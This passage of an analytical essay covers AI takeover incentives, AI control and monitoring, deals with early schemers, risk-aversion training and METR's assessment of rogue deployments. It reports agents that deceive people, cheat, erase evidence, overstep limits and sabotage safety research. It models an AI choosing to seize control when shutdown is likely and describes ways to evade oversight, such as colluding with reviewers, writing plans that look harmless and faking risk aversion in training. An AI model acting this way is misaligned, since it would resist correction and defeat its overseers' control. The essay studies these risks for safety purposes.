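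Property also makes better sanctions possible. A court can fine an AI that has money and scale the fine to the offense, whereas the only serious threat against an AI that owns nothing is to shut it down or retrain it. But an AI can spend its money on weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could forbid such spending, along with an AI's attempts to improve its own capabilities without human oversight. They would base penalties on how much closer a violation brought the AI to escaping control, even if the violation had done no damage yet.

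It is unclear whether those rules would be enough. In the trading game, a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 no matter how rich the AI has become. A real AI with more money might also have a better chance of winning, so the rights that raise C could also raise E. Salib and Goldstein discuss this danger at length, but it is not part of the game.

Salib and Goldstein also limit the argument to what they call moderate-power systems, which are roughly as capable as humans, with a wide margin on either side. Humans can reliably control a weaker system and do not need to bargain with it. The paper puts today's systems in this weaker group, including GPT-4, which its owner could turn off at once. An AI at the other extreme could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing, and would have nothing to gain from trade. Salib and Goldstein write of this case, "We are dead either way," because rights would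 make no difference to such a system.

They expect most systems to stay short of that extreme for a long time. Even an AI that is better than people at everything might pay them to do its less valuable work, because its own time would be worth more elsewhere. They accept that this trade could fail if AIs ran short of something people need to live, such as energy. The argument for trade is therefore weakest for the AIs that would be hardest to stop, and it leaves open how long human leverage could last.

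### What shutdown risk does to a cooperative AI

In the prisoner's dilemma, the AI can be sure that humans will attack. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) replaces that certainty with a probability, which makes it possible to calculate how much the risk of shutdown reduces the value of cooperating. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work.)

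The AI earns a reward r in every period in which it runs. If it complies, there is a probability p in each period that humans shut it down for good. Otherwise it can confront them, which means taking control so that they can never shut it down. Confrontation has a one-time cost, written here as K because Saklakov's own letter for it is C. The AI earns nothing in the period of the confrontation and then earns r in every later period without risk. With a discount factor of d per period, the two choices are worth:

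Complying: r / (1 − d(1 − p))

Confronting: dr / (1 − d) − K

If the AI earns a reward of 1 per period, has a discount factor of 0.99 and faces a 1 percent risk of shutdown each period, complying is worth 1/(1 − 0.9801), or 50.25. Confronting is worth 99 − K, where K is what the AI would lose by confronting, so it complies if K is more than 48.75. If it could also earn its reward during the period of confrontation, confronting would be worth 100 − K, and K would have to be more than 49.75 for it to comply.

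The AI in this example complies with everything that humans ask. Without any shutdown risk, complying would be worth 100 to it, so a 1 percent risk per period has removed half the value. The formulas give these results for other levels of risk:

| Shutdown risk per period | Value of complying | Cost needed to deter a takeover that is sure to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | None |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 |
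| 1% | 50.3 | 48.7 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 82.2 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 |

Saklakov's formulas give more mixed results than his conclusion that a misaligned AI will almost always want to take control sooner or later. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent shutdown risk would not try to take control if the penalty for confrontation were greater than about 3.7 periods of reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would comply even with no penalty for confrontation and a 50 percent chance of shutdown in every period, because it cares too little about the future to give up one period's reward.

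A more serious limitation is the assumption that confrontation always succeeds. This assumption sets q, the chance that nobody ever reverses the seizure, to 1. Monitoring, sandboxes and rapid shutdown work mainly by making seizures fail, so the model cannot show their main effect.

Failure is easy to add back to the model. Suppose K is 10, the other numbers stay the same, and a failed takeover ends in permanent shutdown. A developer then introduces a system that detects takeovers and shuts the AI down.

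| What the developer's shutdown system does | C | E | Does the AI cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet, and every takeover succeeds | 50.3 | 89.0 | No |
| Stops half of all takeovers | 50.3 | 39.5 | Yes |
| Stops half, but false alarms raise the risk to a cooperative AI from 1% to 5% per period | 16.8 | 39.5 | No |
| Stops nine in ten, with the same false alarms | 16.8 | −0.1 | Yes |

Shutting down AIs that defect lowers E, but if cooperative AIs also risk being shut down, C falls too. With no false alarms, stopping half of all takeovers is enough to make the AI cooperate. If the developer still stops half of them but also shuts down cooperative AIs by mistake, the AI has less to lose and tries to take control.

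This assumes that a shutdown caused by a false alarm is permanent. If the developer restarted the AI after each mistake, the AI would lose only one period's reward each time, and C would fall only from about 50 to about 48. A developer that can reverse mistaken shutdowns can therefore use rapid shutdown quite freely. Deleting a model on suspicion alone weakens the incentive to cooperate much more, at least for an AI that wants to keep running. An AI that would be equally happy for its successor to continue the work loses little from either temporary shutdown or deletion.

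Shutdowns that happen however well the AI behaves also count towards p, whether they are routine retirements or the result of human nervousness. Saklakov adds a human player who can shut the AI down first, and finds that peace is stable only if confrontation would leave the AI worse off. He treats the AI's incentive as fixed, but notes that it could grow if the AI expected an attack, which amounts to a higher p. Nervous humans might then shut down more systems, which would give the remaining ones less reason to cooperate and make the humans more nervous. Saklakov suggests that groups of people who trust one another not to misuse AI could agree to keep p low.

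The AI might also respond to the shutdown system itself. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent that is certain of its goal has a reason to weaken any human override it expects to hinder that goal, while an agent unsure of its goal may prefer to defer.

### When tight control is still the right choice

A developer could reply that it has no reliable way to raise C, so it should concentrate on lowering E. This reply is strong under present law, because an AI that was promised computing time in return for years of good work could not sue for it, and the company could break the promise without penalty. Suppose the reward would be worth 60 to the AI, but the AI thinks it has only a one in ten chance of getting it. The promise then adds 6 to C, although the company may bear the full cost of the reward if it keeps the promise. Limits on access lower E whether or not the AI trusts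 the developer, and regardless of what it would use the resources for.

The last row of the table shows that strict control can work even if it makes cooperation less attractive. False alarms cut C by two thirds, but stopping nine takeovers in ten cut E by more. Saklakov accepts that extensive controls could make confrontation a losing choice for an AI whose goals remain misaligned. Even Salib and Goldstein, who argue for AI rights, think an off-switch that works only some of the time would help prevent conflict, because the AI would have to account for the chance of being shut down.

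Strict control is hardest to rely on when C is close to zero. An AI that expects nothing from cooperating will attempt any seizure with a positive expected payoff, so the controls have to bring E down to zero. If C is 5, they only have to bring E down to 5. Even a developer that can't offer an AI much therefore has a reason to preserve the little the AI already gets from cooperating.

Some ways of doing this require almost no sacrifice from the developer. A developer can remove access that the agent's work never required, which lowers E and usually leaves C unchanged. It can save a model that it has stopped on suspicion, and restart it if the suspicion proves wrong. The AI also has more reason to believe in a practice like this than in a large future reward, because the developer would lose very little by following through. Thompson's AI believes in a sanction that takes little to impose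 for the same reason.

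## How small the AI's chance of success must be

A developer that has kept C, the value of cooperating, above zero still has to know how far to lower q, the AI's chance of permanently keeping what it seizes. q is hard to estimate because Carlsmith compares cooperating with the AI's best rogue option. Closing nine out of ten routes to a seizure does not help if the AI preferred the tenth. The developer can also only account for the routes it knows about, and the AI may know others.

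### Plans that people could not foresee or recognize

Carlsmith's main worry is that advanced AIs might seize power using strategies that people could neither devise nor recognize as harmful while the AI was carrying them out. People couldn't block such a strategy in advance, and reviewers could read and approve every step without realizing it was harmful.

Defenders can lose even to plans that an ordinary human could devise. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one guarding a painting in a museum and the other trying to steal it. The guard could have thought of any single way to steal it, but there are too many ways to block them all, and most look innocent until it is too late.

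Recognizing a harmful plan in progress is usually easier than foreseeing it, so Carlsmith considers oversight especially useful. He also recommends having a team attack the barriers to test them. If an escape would take five steps, the team can try each step separately, so that no single success lets anything out. A failed attack is limited evidence that the barriers work, because the AI may find a route the team missed, and any AI systems on the team may not try their hardest.

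Carlsmith expects that developers would need superhuman reviewers to control a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. Those reviewers would have to be AIs, and if the developer can't trust them, they might collude with the AI they review. Developers can test a reviewer by mixing fake harmful actions into the ones it reviews and seeing whether it flags them. This kind of test works better on a reviewer than on the AI under review, because the AI under review can ignore nearly every opportunity to do harm, real or fake, and act on one in a million. A reviewer that colluded that rarely would flag almost every real attempt and ruin it. Carlsmith still calls relying on untrusted reviewers at this level "extremely dicey", since a superintelligence might collude in ways that nobody would recognize.

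### What a sample of reviewed actions can catch

Reviewers can't read every action an AI takes, even if they would recognize any harmful one. If they read a randomly chosen share s of the actions, the chance that they see none of n harmful actions is (1 − s)ⁿ. Suppose a seizure takes five harmful actions. The chance that reviewers see none of them is 59 percent (0.9⁵) if they read 10 percent of all actions, and 3 percent (0.5⁵) if they read half.

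Both figures depend on the assumption that reviewers recognize what they see. The table gives the chance that all five actions go undetected under that assumption and under two less favorable ones.

| Share of actions reviewed | Reviewers recognize every harmful action they read | Reviewers recognize half of the harmful actions they read | One plan in four looks harmless at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
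| 10% | 59% | 77% | 69% |
| 50% | 3% | 24% | 27% |
| 100% | 0% | 3% | 25% |

Careless reviewers are a manageable problem, because the AI has to get past them five times, and having them read more makes that unlikely. A plan that looks harmless throughout is a much worse problem. Reading everything instead of half lowers the last column by only two points, and after that the developer needs better reviewers rather than more of them.

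In the earlier example of an AI that could permanently seize 1,000 units, the AI cooperated if q, its chance of success, was below about 0.8 percent. If reading any one harmful action is enough to stop the seizure, reviewers have to read 62 percent of all actions to bring q below that level for a five-step plan. They have to read 91 percent for a two-step plan, but only about 5 percent for a 100-step plan. A developer that can't afford more reviewers can therefore try to make a seizure take more steps, for example by requiring separate permissions for each part.

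Review can also come too late. If an AI needs to take a thousand harmful actions, reviewers will almost certainly read some of them. But if it can take all thousand in ten minutes and review starts an hour later, reviewers will discover a seizure that has already happened. They may still shorten T, the holding time, but they won't lower q. Stopping the AI also isn't always safe. Carlsmith's extreme case is an AI fighting a war, where freezing it would let the enemy advance.

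An AI that rarely attempts a seizure could also get through a trial period undetected. Suppose a developer reads everything a new model does in its first 10,000 tasks, and the model attempts a seizure in one task out of 100,000. The developer has a 90 percent chance of seeing no attempt during the trial. Over the next million tasks, the model will make about ten attempts. If reviewers read 10 percent of its actions in that period, each five-step attempt has a 59 percent chance of going unseen.

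Carlsmith regards scarce and slow review as less fundamental than the recognition problem. Trustworthy AI reviewers would be cheaper and faster than people, and a developer could get more review by spending more on computing power. That seems right for the first two columns of the table, but neither measure helps with the last.

### When a lower chance changes the AI's decision

Carlsmith nevertheless concludes that partial restriction is useful, because even a superintelligence has less incentive to go rogue if success is harder. He also concludes that restriction is best suited to AIs short of superintelligence, because people are more likely to recognize what those systems are doing. He hopes developers can use these restricted systems to learn how to make later ones safe.

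The first conclusion is true in that a lower q always means a lower E, but whether the AI then decides differently depends heavily on its attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, shows this with a misaligned AI that wants paperclips and can turn every unit of resources into the same number of them. If this AI is risk-neutral and thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe for it to cooperate.

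If controls halved the AI's chance of success, the smallest offer that would persuade it not to try would fall from half the universe to a quarter. The AI would have much less incentive to try, but it still would, because nobody can offer it a quarter of the universe, and it wouldn't believe anyone who did.

A risk-averse AI values each additional unit of resources less than the one before. It might prefer $40 for certain to a coin toss for $100. Forethought suggests training AIs to have roughly this attitude, with a utility function that rises steeply at first and then levels off.

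This illustration uses a function of that shape with an invented scale. The AI's utility is 1 − e^(−x/k), where x is its share of all resources and k is one millionth. Owning nothing gives it a utility of 0, owning k gives it 0.63, and owning 5k gives it 0.993. Owning everything gives it 1, to hundreds of thousands of decimal places. A chance q of taking everything is therefore worth q to the AI. It accepts a guaranteed share x instead if 1 − e^(−x/k) is at least q. The smallest share it accepts is −k ln(1 − q).

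| Chance of taking everything | Smallest offer a risk-neutral AI accepts | Smallest offer this risk-averse AI accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% of all resources | about 0.01k, or one hundred-millionth |
| 50% | 50% of all resources | about 0.7k, or 0.7 millionths |
| 99% | 99% of all resources | about 4.6k, or 4.6 millionths |

A developer can usually offer only a limited amount and wants to know how high q, the AI's chance of success, can be before the AI stops cooperating. If the developer can offer one millionth of all resources for certain, the risk-neutral AI cooperates only if q is below one in a million, while the risk-averse AI cooperates at any q up to 63 percent. Lowering q from 70 to 60 percent is therefore enough to make the risk-averse AI cooperate, but lowering it from 50 to 1 percent doesn't change the risk-neutral AI's decision.

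The AI's attitude to risk also affects which controls are worth having. A risk-neutral AI responds about equally to a smaller gain and to a smaller chance of keeping it, but this risk-averse AI values half of everything as much as all of it. Limiting the size of a grand seizure therefore doesn't deter this AI until it could take only a few millionths of everything. Monitoring and sandboxing matter more against that kind of seizure because they lower the chance of success.

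Training an AI to avoid gambles can make it more willing to steal small amounts that nobody is likely to miss. Forethought describes an AI that can either cooperate for a 51 percent chance of getting $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success. An AI with the degree of risk aversion that Forethought uses as its main example would cooperate, but by the same formula, one ten times as risk-averse would steal. Limited permissions are a good defense against such small thefts.

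### What the AI has to believe about payment

The offers in the table are certain, but a real AI would have doubts about getting paid. In Forethought's main example, the AI has the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. It gives a rebellion a 50 percent chance of success and people a 51 percent chance of keeping their promise, yet it cooperates for about $394. That is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future pay at 10 percent a year. A risk-neutral AI with the same doubts would need 98 percent of what it would gain from a successful rebellion.

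If the AI thought payment was less likely than a successful rebellion, no sum would be large enough. Its utility can't rise above 1, so a 49 percent chance of payment is worth at most 0.49 to it, while a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe is worth 0.50. For this kind of AI, q, the chance that a rebellion succeeds, has to be lower than its confidence in being paid. A developer can raise that confidence or lower q. If it left the AI's confidence at 51 percent and used controls to lower q to 25 percent, the payment needed would fall from $394 to about $67.

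This also limits what a rival could do. Carlsmith worries that a coalition of rogue AIs might bid against people for an AI's help and drive up the price. Forethought replies that an AI of this kind would prefer an offer of $394 from a party it thinks is 51 percent likely to keep its word to an offer of the whole universe from a party it thinks is 50 percent likely to do so.

Forethought also allows for an AI that is less easily satisfied. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01 is nearly risk-neutral about sums of $1,000, and would want about $3.94 million under the same doubts. That is roughly $1,000 a day, which might be a reasonable wage for an AI capable enough to have even odds of taking over the world. The bill would grow with the number of copies, though. Forethought recommends paying each running copy separately, because a copy may not care about money that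 goes to the others. A million copies would cost $100,000 a day at 10 cents each, and $1 billion a day at $1,000 each.

An AI that is almost certain it could seize resources can't be paid to cooperate, even if it is very risk-averse, because it will hardly ever be more confident of receiving the payment than of succeeding. Forethought accepts this and expects deals to work with the less powerful AIs developed earlier.

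### Why early systems are the likelier partners

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues for concentrating on early schemers. A schemer is a misaligned AI that behaves well for strategic reasons while waiting for a better opportunity. Redwood Research calls a schemer early if it has at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future, either directly or through a successor that shares its goals.

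The argument opens with a story set in 2028, in which a company has an AI that would like to take power but knows it can't, partly because of the company's control measures. The AI does most of its work as asked, quietly sabotages some safety research, and never attempts a takeover, so the company never learns that it is misaligned. Nine months later, the company deploys a more capable misaligned model, which eventually takes over.

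Controls kept q low in this story, and the first AI cooperated in the sense that it seized nothing. But the company learned nothing from this about what the AI wanted, and it later built a system that the same controls could not contain. Redwood Research thinks a deal could have prevented this. The company might have paid the early AI to reveal its misalignment, stop its sabotage and report the security weaknesses it had found.

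The AI would have had good reason to accept, because its alternatives were poor. It could expect the company to replace it soon, so it could hope for influence only through its successors. A successor might happen to share its goals, but training could just as easily produce different ones. A successor might also reward it for its help, but the AI could not negotiate with a successor that did not exist yet, whereas it could already talk to people. Or the AI could try to shape the successor's goals during training, but it would have to do so in secret and with little feedback, and the company had already failed to do this openly with its own model.

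For these reasons Redwood Research thinks that even an early AI with a linear interest in resources might make a deal. As an invented example, suppose that without a deal the early AI has a 1 percent chance of controlling everything, a later AI with different goals has a 49 percent chance, and people have a 50 percent chance. With the early AI's help, people could raise their own chance to 80 percent and cut the later AI's to 20. Suppose they promised the early AI 5 percent of all resources if they stayed in control. The early AI could then expect 4 percent of resources instead of 1, and people could expect 76 percent instead of 50. The AI would still gain if it thought people were only 50 percent likely to keep their promise.

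But no company can promise 5 percent of all future resources, so a risk-neutral AI remains expensive to make a deal with even when its chance of success is small. Redwood Research considers credible promises the main bottleneck and proposes a foundation whose trustees would hold money on an AI's behalf. It is more hopeful about AIs that would be content with a modest amount, perhaps because they mainly care about their own well-being or about a cause people could support anyway, such as animal welfare.

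### Whether anyone can tell how an AI feels about risk

How much a developer must offer an AI to cooperate depends on the AI's attitude to risk, which the developer can't observe directly. Asking the AI is of little use because, as Redwood Research points out, each side in a negotiation has reasons to misrepresent its attitude to risk. An AI might claim to be hard to satisfy in order to get higher pay, or claim to be content with very little in order to get looser controls.

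Tests are slightly better evidence. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, had models choose between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, and varied the sure amount until the model switched. For a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6 tokens. GPT-5.6 switched at about 9.5, which the method counts as risk-neutral. Newer models were generally closer to risk-neutral, and Mikaelson and colleagues think this is probably because they calculate the gamble's average payoff and choose whichever is larger, that or the sure amount. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose, so risk neutrality is not simply a result of greater capability.

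Four frontier models also became more risk-averse as the average payoff of the gambles rose from $10 to $10 million. Opus 5 valued the smallest gamble about 5 percent below its average payoff and the largest about 15 percent below. Testing a model at one scale would therefore have been misleading about its risk aversion at another.

Opus 5's answers became more cautious as the stakes rose, but by far less than Forethought wants. The largest gamble paid either $5 million or $15 million, and Opus 5 treated it as equal to roughly $8.5 million for certain. An AI with Forethought's main utility function would treat it as equal to about $5,000,069, and even the AI that wanted $3.94 million would put it at only about $5.7 million. If Opus 5 acted on its answers, it would cost much more to satisfy than either of those AIs.

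Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's choices between lotteries may not predict how it acts as an agent. They also tested only lotteries with even odds, whereas an attempted takeover is more likely to offer a small chance of an enormous gain.

Training can also change an AI's attitude to risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) compared 50 language models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty systematically made models more risk-averse. The developers presumably didn't intend this effect, and later training for another purpose, such as better investment returns, could accidentally reverse it.

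### Training an AI to be risk-averse

Forethought responds to this objection that developers should deliberately train AIs to be risk-averse, and that this training is more likely to succeed than training for most goals. Risk aversion is easy to reward correctly because a formula gives the right answer to any choice between gambles, whereas it is hard to check whether an AI has followed instructions across a million lines of code. The training also leaves room for error, because many different degrees of risk aversion would work, even if the AI ends up with the wrong goal.

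The most serious difficulty is that an AI might fake risk aversion in training. Forethought concedes that an AI with large ambitions that is already scheming may pass the training and rebel after release. It proposes training early, before the AI understands its situation well enough to fake anything. Risk aversion seems quick to learn. In one experiment Forethought cites, a single pass over 32 examples made GPT-4o choose risk-averse options and describe itself as risk-averse.

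An AI might also decide to give up the preference, since choosing a 51 percent chance of $394 over a 50 percent chance of the universe looks absurd. Forethought answers that the preference is odd but consistent. Nobody could exploit it with a series of bets, the AI would make the same choices whether it was rich or poor, and an AI that rejects a gamble once would also reject a hundred independent repetitions. The standard arguments for giving up the preference therefore don't apply. An AI could still decide that its developers had imposed the preference and try to get rid of it for that reason.

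The larger practical question is whether training on small sums carries over to large ones, since no developer can offer an AI control of the world in training. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) similarly trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to choose cautiously at low stakes, then tested it at astronomical stakes. Forethought says the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly.

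A follow-up suggests that the model may have partly learned the format of the questions. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared the earlier training methods with their own. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to behave as if they always had that description in front of them. The test questions resembled this one: an AI with $70,000 can take an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000, and it loses everything if its choice fails. The risk-averse character takes the first option.

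When Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the questions, the best character-trained Qwen models still made the target choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with only 46 to 57 percent for Qwen models trained directly on the original questions. When the questions had no list of options, the directly trained models often staked their whole budget on the gamble. But on the Gemma models, direct training did at least as well as character training, so neither method is reliably better.

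The training also had side effects. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models also came to prefer short-term reward more strongly. That could weaken one part of the plan. Forethought and Redwood Research both suggest paying AIs later for work that people can't yet judge, and a short-sighted AI gives little weight to later pay. It would also give less weight to a takeover that took years.

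These experiments show that developers can steer a model's answers about risk. But the answers concerned imaginary money, and none of the models had a real opportunity to seize anything. A developer would take a large risk by loosening its controls because a model did well on such a test.

Until better evidence exists, it is safer to assume that an AI is at least risk-neutral. If cooperating is worth a thousandth of what the AI could permanently take, and a failed seizure brings it nothing, its chance of taking and keeping those resources must be no more than one in a thousand for cooperating to be the better choice. If the developer puts nine tenths of the resources out of reach, that limit rises to one in a hundred.

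## METR's assessment of what AI agents inside four companies could seize

A developer can't observe q, the chance that an AI would keep what it seized. The developer can get a rough idea of q by studying what its agents can do, how they behave and how well staff could catch and stop them. METR, a nonprofit research organization, studied these questions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

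METR tests how well AI systems carry out substantial tasks on their own, including dangerous ones such as cyberattacks and resisting shutdown. It also works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical support to the European AI Office, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

METR asked whether the companies' agents could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent might secretly start copies of itself on its developer's processors and give them work it chose. Like ROME's cryptocurrency mining, this would be expropriation, but ROME was running in training that its developers had started.

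### What the companies let METR see

Companies usually assess the risks of a single model when they release it. That can be too late to prevent a rogue deployment, because a company's staff may use the model before then. METR therefore assessed each company as a whole, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically without waiting for a new release.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

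METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. In the formula for E, the expropriation payoff, means and opportunity determine how much an agent could take and how long it could keep it. Motive depends on what the agent wants.

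### Able to start small, unable to last

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

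The agents were capable engineers. When progress was easy to check, as when rewriting an existing program or making one run faster, they completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In MirrorCode, one of METR's tests, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed versions of this task that would take a person weeks.

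The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. METR based these conclusions on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and on eight open-ended challenges, including working out how to mimic sunlight. It also used the companies' reports about their own use of agents.

The agents' uneven skills help explain why starting a deployment was easier than keeping it running. An agent writing a program can run it, see an error and try again, but an agent hiding from a security team doesn't find out whether the team has noticed it until the team acts, and by then it may be too late to try again.

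METR's evidence on motive came mostly from real misconduct. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It rated incidents on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and what it did to avoid detection. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes an internal OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence. It also describes an Anthropic agent that cheated on a task after a programmer had told it not to.

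METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment and to benchmarks that test whether a model is inclined to misbehave. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that training may simply have taught models to game companies' alignment benchmarks.

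The models' opportunity to seize resources was limited mainly by their need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. The companies told METR that their most capable models could not carry out a long series of reasoning steps without a chain of thought. METR also tested models on four benchmarks with no written reasoning. If planning a seizure is hard enough to require written reasoning, a reviewer who reads it has a good chance of seeing the plan. METR concluded that monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work. It found that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but had caught many instances of harmful behavior.

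Being able to read an agent's reasoning is especially useful for catching a plan that looks harmless at every step, because the reasoning may reveal a purpose that the actions don't. In the earlier example, if the written reasoning exposed half of such plans, reviewers who read everything would miss 12.5 percent of seizures instead of 25 percent.

This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. If a company rewarded reasoning that looks good to a reader, the model could learn to write innocent text without changing its plans. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, and METR ran its own experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be.

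### What such a deployment would have been worth

The formula for E gives one interpretation of METR's finding. METR did not estimate what a rogue deployment would be worth to an AI, so the table uses invented numbers for an AI that expects 10 units from cooperating and faces no sanction. As before, V is the value of a seizure the AI keeps, g is the AI's gain per day until shutdown, and T is the holding time in days.

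| Rogue deployment | V | g | q | T | E | Does the AI cooperate at C = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, and found within a week | 100 | 0.1 | 1% | 7 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Large, and the company hunts it down | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 5 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Large, and harder to hunt down | 1,000 | 1 | 2% | 10 | 29.8 | No |
| Small, and unnoticed for four months | 100 | 0.1 | 1% | 120 | 12.9 | No |

If a deployment is small and the company soon finds it, V is low and T is short, so the AI gains very little. A large deployment would be valuable if the AI could keep it, but METR found that agents could not have made one survive a determined effort to shut it down. On this interpretation, the cap held mainly because the AI could not have kept what it took. It was still plausible that agents would take something despite the companies' controls.

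What an agent could gain is limited partly by its own abilities as well as by the controls. The same investigation would take longer, and fail more often, against an agent that was better at hiding. A more capable agent could account for the entire difference between the two large deployments in the table, with the company's staff and software unchanged.

The agents' own goals may also have kept E low, since V is close to zero for an agent that only wants to finish its current task. The lack of known attempts to gain long-term power is therefore weak evidence that the controls deterred the agents, which may not have wanted power enough to need deterring.

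METR's two tests of robustness apply once a company is investigating or trying to shut something down. They don't cover the last row of the table, because a small deployment might not give anyone a reason to do either. It gains a tenth as much per day as the large deployment, but over four months it would gain more than twice as much as the large one does before shutdown. The agents' weakness at stealth makes a four-month run less likely but doesn't rule it out.

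The finding is also too imprecise to settle the comparison between C and E. If the holding time is five days, the AI considering a large deployment would stop cooperating once q rose above about 0.5 percent. METR's statement that an agent cannot make its deployment highly robust is consistent with either a 0.1 percent or a 1 percent chance of keeping it. A developer can learn more from the finding about a risk-averse AI of the kind Forethought describes, which would cooperate for a modest reward even at a much higher q.

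### Where the companies had influence

METR's agreements did not let the four companies veto its public report. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit certain evaluations for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments.

METR states that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could have left silently, for any reason, before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew. A company with embarrassing results would have had the most reason to leave, so the four that stayed may look better than the industry as a whole.

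The companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. Some of the removed details supported METR's main claims, so METR published less evidence for them than it had.

METR also needs good relations with the companies it assesses, and says this affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its core assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers can't learn whose agents came closest to a robust deployment or which company would have been slowest to stop one.

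METR stands by its conclusions despite all this. The pressures it describes mostly favor the companies, so they cast more doubt on its conclusion that agents couldn't make a deployment robust than on its conclusion that they could start one. Readers of the pilot had to trust METR's judgment a good deal. Cotra argues that outside assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because there are no settled methods for measuring this kind of risk and readers otherwise have to rely on the assessor's judgment.

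### The expected rise and the planned repeat

METR did not expect its reassuring conclusion to last. It predicted that the plausible robustness of rogue deployments would "increase substantially in the coming months" as capabilities advanced. In the fuller wording that Futurism quotes, this prediction applies if companies do not strengthen alignment, security and monitoring. In the formula, q and T would rise while the controls stayed the same.

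The prediction gained some support in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR investigated the attack in August. Cotra compared it with the incidents of six months earlier and wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). One investigator's impression of one episode can't replace a second assessment of all four companies.

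METR tentatively planned that second look for late 2026. A search of news up to late November found no repeat of the four-company report, though METR may still produce one. METR is a nonprofit, and money may be a constraint. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought funds for three main lines of work, including risk assessment, and estimated that each could use about $5 million in 2026.

A repeat of the assessment would also involve agents that are harder to test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. If benchmarks can no longer show what agents are unable to do, METR will have to rely more on evidence about motive and opportunity.

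Meanwhile, METR published three narrower assessments, all of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. These terms were weaker than those METR had in the pilot.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more non-public data than the pilot, but it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research and did not return to the pilot's question about rogue deployments. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the result as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between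 March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. If that is right, conclusions about what agents can't do now go out of date sooner.

METR also published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

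METR's access has improved since the pilot, at least at one company. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public, but it can't veto METR's findings on risk.

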